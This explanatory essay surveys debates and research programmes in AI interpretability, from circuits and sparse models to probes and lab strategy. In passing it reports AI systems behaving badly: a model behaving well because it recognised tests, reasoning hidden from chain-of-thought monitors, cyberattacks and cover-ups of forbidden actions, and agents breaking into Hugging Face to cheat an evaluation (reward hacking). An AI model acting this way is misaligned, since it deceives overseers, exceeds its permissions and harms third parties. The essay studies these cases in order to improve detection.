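Some of the reasons were technical. Bigger autoencoders found concepts that smaller ones had missed, which suggested that the smaller ones' errors contained real information and not just noise. When researchers switch off one component of a model, others may compensate, so the experiment can mislead researchers about what the component did. And the behaviour that matters most now often involves long chains of reasoning and the use of tools, so explaining one step leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

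The team's other reason was that partial understanding had proved useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it was recognising that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, and when they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The subtraction might have introduced misbehaviour instead of revealing it, although Google DeepMind's team doubted this. In a talk the day after the post appeared, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that work aimed at near-complete understanding had been basically useless for this problem. He still rated autoencoders highly for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of.

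In a footnote to the post, the team suggests that networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, along with "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also affect performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the structure but made little progress on the heuristics. On this view, Olah was right that networks contain structure people can understand, but it was a mistake to expect everything in them to be like that. The team said its change of course didn't depend on this picture being correct.

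People may doubt that frontier models can be fully understood because they doubt that there is a structure to understand, that people can grasp all of it, or that people can do so in time for it to matter. Testing each doubt requires different evidence.

### Does the structure exist?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, support the field but argue that it rests on an unproved conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The conjecture is that humans can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless this is true.

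The claim that networks contain structure if they generalise is easier to defend than the rest of the conjecture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as compressibility, meaning that a shorter description can reproduce the observations. A pendulum has structure because one equation and its starting conditions give its position at every later time. The argument is that a network that handles new cases well must have picked up regularities in its training data, since one trained on random data can memorise it but has nothing to generalise from.

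The structure may still not make sense to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is a compressed description that usually doesn't help anyone understand the original. They also require a faithful explanation to match the model's intermediate steps, because two different algorithms can give the same answers. The explanation of modular addition comes close to meeting this standard, but nobody has an explanation of a frontier model that does.

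The best reply is that researchers can test the conjecture one case at a time, even where a model has gone beyond human knowledge. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues had extracted concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman chess program, and taught them to grandmasters using positions the players had been unable to solve. This is direct evidence that people can learn at least some of the alien concepts Olah expected in very capable models. But Nanda knew of no other example, and he thought chess was easier than most subjects.

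### Can people grasp all of it?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. They think researchers should study patterns of activity across many neurons rather than try to build up an explanation from individual neurons and circuits, just as meteorologists forecast rain without following every molecule.

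Their central argument is that an advanced model is probably too large to compress into an explanation someone can hold in mind. Its weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, so it would have to compress the weights by more than a billion to one. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller.

Nanda's toy network supports this argument but also shows its limits. The network had more than 200,000 weights, yet its algorithm can be described in three steps, and removing everything else from its output improved its performance. So a network can be much larger than the shortest good explanation of it. But this network did addition, which follows a rule, and much of the information in a language model doesn't follow one. Researchers might find a short explanation of how a model retrieves facts, but a list of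 the facts would still be enormous.

But an explanation doesn't have to fit in one person's head. Programmers don't remember every line of a large program, but they can look up the part they need. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, also used programming as a comparison in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal defence of the goal that Nanda's team had just given up. He compared partial methods to finding a bug by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal false assumptions that the programmer didn't know they were making.

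Gao and his colleagues trained new models with sparse connections and could explain a simple behaviour with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person could often understand one of these circuits in a day. A well-known circuit from 2022, which explained a language model behaviour of roughly similar complexity, included more than two dozen attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier tokens). Each head had 64 channels, making over 1,500 in total, and the explanation didn't cover the neurons. Gao acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because his team built models to be readable while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one.

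A commenter on Gao's post replied that looking up the relevant part of a model isn't enough to be certain of an answer, because you need all the detail to know that nothing hidden elsewhere would overturn it. The commenter also asked why work that settles for less than certainty should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter seems right that a guarantee requires all the detail. But work that falls short of a guarantee can still be much more ambitious than a probe for one property, and Gao's debugger would be valuable even if it sometimes missed a bug.

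Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases is harder to answer. A short explanation describes the general pattern and leaves out the exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers identified components that seemed responsible for a task, but these performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Better methods may reduce this problem, but success on typical inputs won't show that they have solved it.

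Their verdict that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases in which interpretability improved models, starting with a 2013 method that helped its inventors find a state-of-the-art image classifier. Nanda also cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most teams succeeded, and one that used a sparse autoencoder won easily. But none of these successes required fully understanding a model, so they support Nanda's current position at least as well as Olah's.

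### Can they do it in time?

Google DeepMind's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would arrive two to five years after its post. Gao hopes that researchers will first build a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and use what they learn to build a readable GPT-2. He accepts that his sparse training method can't itself scale to frontier models. He wrote that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests of an explanation that he and his colleagues can think of.

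Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

Gao replies that short deadlines don't make the quicker methods reliable. If researchers don't know why a safety technique works, they can't tell when it will stop working, and future AI will probably be very different from today's models. He expects many pragmatic methods to fail at some point. Nanda's team agrees that ambitious work should continue as "one bet among several", but thinks an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere. The team would also judge ambitious projects by whether they help with real tasks, while Gao wants to measure how faithfully an explanation reproduces the model.

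The time needed to fully understand a frontier model depends heavily on how much of the work AI can do. Another commenter on Gao's post, who favours the ambitious approach, thought a promising project might need ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. Goodfire's agents can describe individual neurons, but nobody has yet shown that agents can combine such descriptions into an explanation of a frontier model.

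## What research follows from the belief, and from doubting it?

A researcher who believes that networks have understandable parts has reason to study the parts first and build up to the whole, even if the early results have no practical use. A researcher who doubts it will usually do better to pick a concrete problem, such as detecting harmful requests, and try whatever tools might solve it. But the choice also depends on how soon dangerous systems might arrive and how useful partial understanding would be, so a change in a laboratory's plans doesn't necessarily mean its researchers have changed their minds about what networks are like inside.

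### Why Olah makes the bet

Olah told 80,000 Hours that he studies small pieces of networks because he can be objective about what he finds there. Networks are very easy to misunderstand, and a circuit small enough to write by hand gives researchers a reliable starting point, even if understanding it is far from understanding a large model.

He also thought the research could pay off even if it fell well short of its aim. He described a descending scale of outcomes for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly:

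1. People understand everything in the system and can be confident that it isn't lying to them or manipulating them.
2. People understand only a slice that matters for safety. For example, they might understand a model's social reasoning well enough to tell whether it is being manipulative right now.
3. People catch problems with some probability, without claiming to catch every problem of any kind. When they find one, they get to start over with a new system.
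4. People catch some of the problems in the systems that lead up to the powerful one. They may not trust their checks on the final system, but they have learned how common such problems are, so society can judge the risk better.

Even the third outcome could be worth a lot. Suppose that one in five newly trained models has a dangerous flaw, and that a check catches half of the flawed models and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 models, 80 are sound, 10 have a flaw that the check misses, and the company discards the other 10 and tries again. The chance that a model it releases is flawed is then

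10 ÷ (80 + 10) ≈ 11%

instead of 20%. This assumes that each attempt is independent. If the training method itself causes the flaw, the company could keep producing flawed models until one gets past the check.

Only the first outcome requires full understanding. Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up on that outcome in 2025 but is still working towards something like the second and third. The team still disagrees with Olah about how to reach them. Olah expected to aim for complete understanding and settle for less if necessary, while the team thinks it will get further by working on the practical problems directly.

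Beyond safety, Olah hopes that people could understand a powerful model well enough to learn what it had learned, an idea known as microscope AI. The chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero are a small example. A microscope would make people smarter, whereas others imagine powerful AI as an agent that acts in the world or an oracle that gives advice. Olah thought a microscope would be harder to achieve than either and probably less competitive, presumably because it's quicker to let a model do a job than to learn how to do it. He still finds the idea beautiful. Even if AI were safe, he said, there would be something sad about a future in which people lived happily in a world they didn't understand.

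Olah told 80,000 Hours that his ideas about safety had often turned out to be wrong and that theorising in advance can easily lead people astray, so he would rather examine real systems. This uncertainty fits his wish for a portfolio of research agendas. One that excited him, which has little to do with circuits, builds on scaling laws. These describe the remarkably regular way a model's loss falls as the model grows. Olah hoped that safety might follow similar laws, so that researchers could estimate how safe a model would be before anyone was able to build it.

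### Amodei's deadline

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the tool he wanted to an MRI scanner. Developers would scan a model for tendencies to deceive people or seek power, use further training to treat any problems they found, and scan the model again to see if the treatment had worked. He said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years.

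He worried that this was too slow. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how such systems worked. He therefore urged other companies to spend more on interpretability and told newcomers it was an ideal time to join the field. He said academics could do much of the work without huge computing resources, and he particularly wanted neuroscientists to take part. He asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting chip exports to China, so that democracies could spend part of a one- or two-year lead on understanding their models.

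Amodei's own figures show how far there was to go. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. That would be

30 million ÷ 1 billion = 3%

of the total, at most. He also expected models to contain millions of circuits, and researchers had traced only a small number by hand.

However, the comparison with an MRI scanner makes the 2027 goal sound more ambitious than it is. A company could reliably detect most problems in a model without understanding most of it, and Anthropic could in principle do so with probes. The goal is therefore closer to the third outcome on Olah's scale than to the first.

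### Anthropic changes its priorities

On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had "shifted substantially" over the previous year. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

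One reason is that developers may be losing another way to monitor their models. They catch a lot of misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, developers will have to read those to monitor it.

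Another reason is that models have already misbehaved outside the laboratory. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people and computers, as well as attempts to cover up forbidden actions. To explain such an incident, investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led it to do so. Lindsey's team has worked hard on these investigations. It also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

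These reasons concern urgency and usefulness, and none is a finding that networks lack readable structure. Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, did give technical reasons for changing course. Still, Anthropic's decision is weak evidence about how the older programme was going. If breaking models down into components had been about to produce reliable monitors, Anthropic's team would have had less reason to shift its effort elsewhere.

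Anthropic still does basic science. Lindsey's team continues to study how models think and how they generalise from their training, but now at several levels of abstraction. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text, and has found what it describes as a mental workspace, which holds thoughts that don't appear in the model's output.

The workspace research introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each of a network's later numbers would change if one of its earlier numbers changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over a large number, N, of positions in text:

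J = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) ÷ N

Researchers apply J to the activations of a middle layer to get a readout, in words, of the concepts the model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. Their improved version sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each cluster, and combines the tables using learned weights:

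J = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w_K J_K, where K is the number of clusters

In practice the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's preliminary tests, the new lens was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. "Texas" would be such a step in the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

The lens can show that a model is representing Texas, but not which components produced that representation or what they do with it. This is much less than Olah originally wanted. But the lens works only because a single fixed table per layer can turn activations into meaningful words, so it relies on some of the regular structure he expected to find.

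### Training models to be readable

Leo Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI, whose sparse models Gao used to defend the ambitious goal, trained new networks to be readable instead of hoping that ordinary ones are. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes the method. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. To find the circuit for a simple task, they removed every part of the model that the task didn't require.

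One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

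A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. Making the weights sparser produced clearer circuits but a less capable model. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Given these limits, no company would build its main product this way. The team also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that the sparse one could help explain the other, but the results were preliminary.

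Gao's results show that a network can process language with mechanisms people can follow, but not that ordinary networks use the same mechanisms. Training special models makes most sense if ordinary ones are hard to read. If Cammarata is right that ordinary networks are mostly readable already, much of that extra effort may be unnecessary.

### Goodfire's bet on neurons and agents

Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, has staked its business on Olah's belief. It explained why after an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. *On Optimism for Interpretability* recounts that OpenAI's expert testers had felt something was off before the release, and argues that better tools might have let them trace that feeling to specific changes in the model. Goodfire wants developers to be able to find the cause of a fault inside a model and in its training data, then fix it with a precise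 edit.

Some of Goodfire's evidence comes from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Goodfire's researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the model's activations. The company hopes to extract new biological principles from such models, which would be a version of microscope AI. It also cites a finding that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, much like the toy network that Nanda studied. This suggests that at least one tidy algorithm isn't limited to toy networks. Goodfire guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time, so it could attribute part of the slow progress to lack of effort. It acknowledged that success wasn't guaranteed and that nobody knew how much of a model's behaviour people could explain.

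At that time Goodfire recommended sparse autoencoders and related methods. Since then, Cammarata has argued that researchers should study a network's own neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments at scale, instead of first trying to extract a list of hypothetical features. Tigges and colleagues used agents in this way to describe neurons. This change of plan reflects new evidence about structure more clearly than any of the others, and the evidence favours Olah. The new plan also makes automation central to the work, although Olah regarded it as a fallback in 2021. Researchers could cover far more of a model, but they would have to trust agents whose mistakes might be hard to spot.

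Goodfire does pragmatic work too. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score by cheating. Goodfire's researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and the probes are efficient enough to watch for it in real time. Their leading example was a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

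OpenAI's security breaches that summer also led it to Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff tried to work out why OpenAI's AI had caused the breaches. OpenAI considered buying the company, in which Anthropic is an investor, for more than $5 billion. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, also in The Information, reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be worth more if it didn't sell, according to an account relayed by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The price shows how badly OpenAI wanted explanations, but it is weak evidence that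 Cammarata is right.

OpenAI and Goodfire are working together anyway. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine its models from within the company. Goodfire's researchers will monitor training runs and help debug them. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, but was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. The arrangement lets Goodfire try its methods on a frontier company's models during training, when OpenAI can correct a fault before any user sees it.
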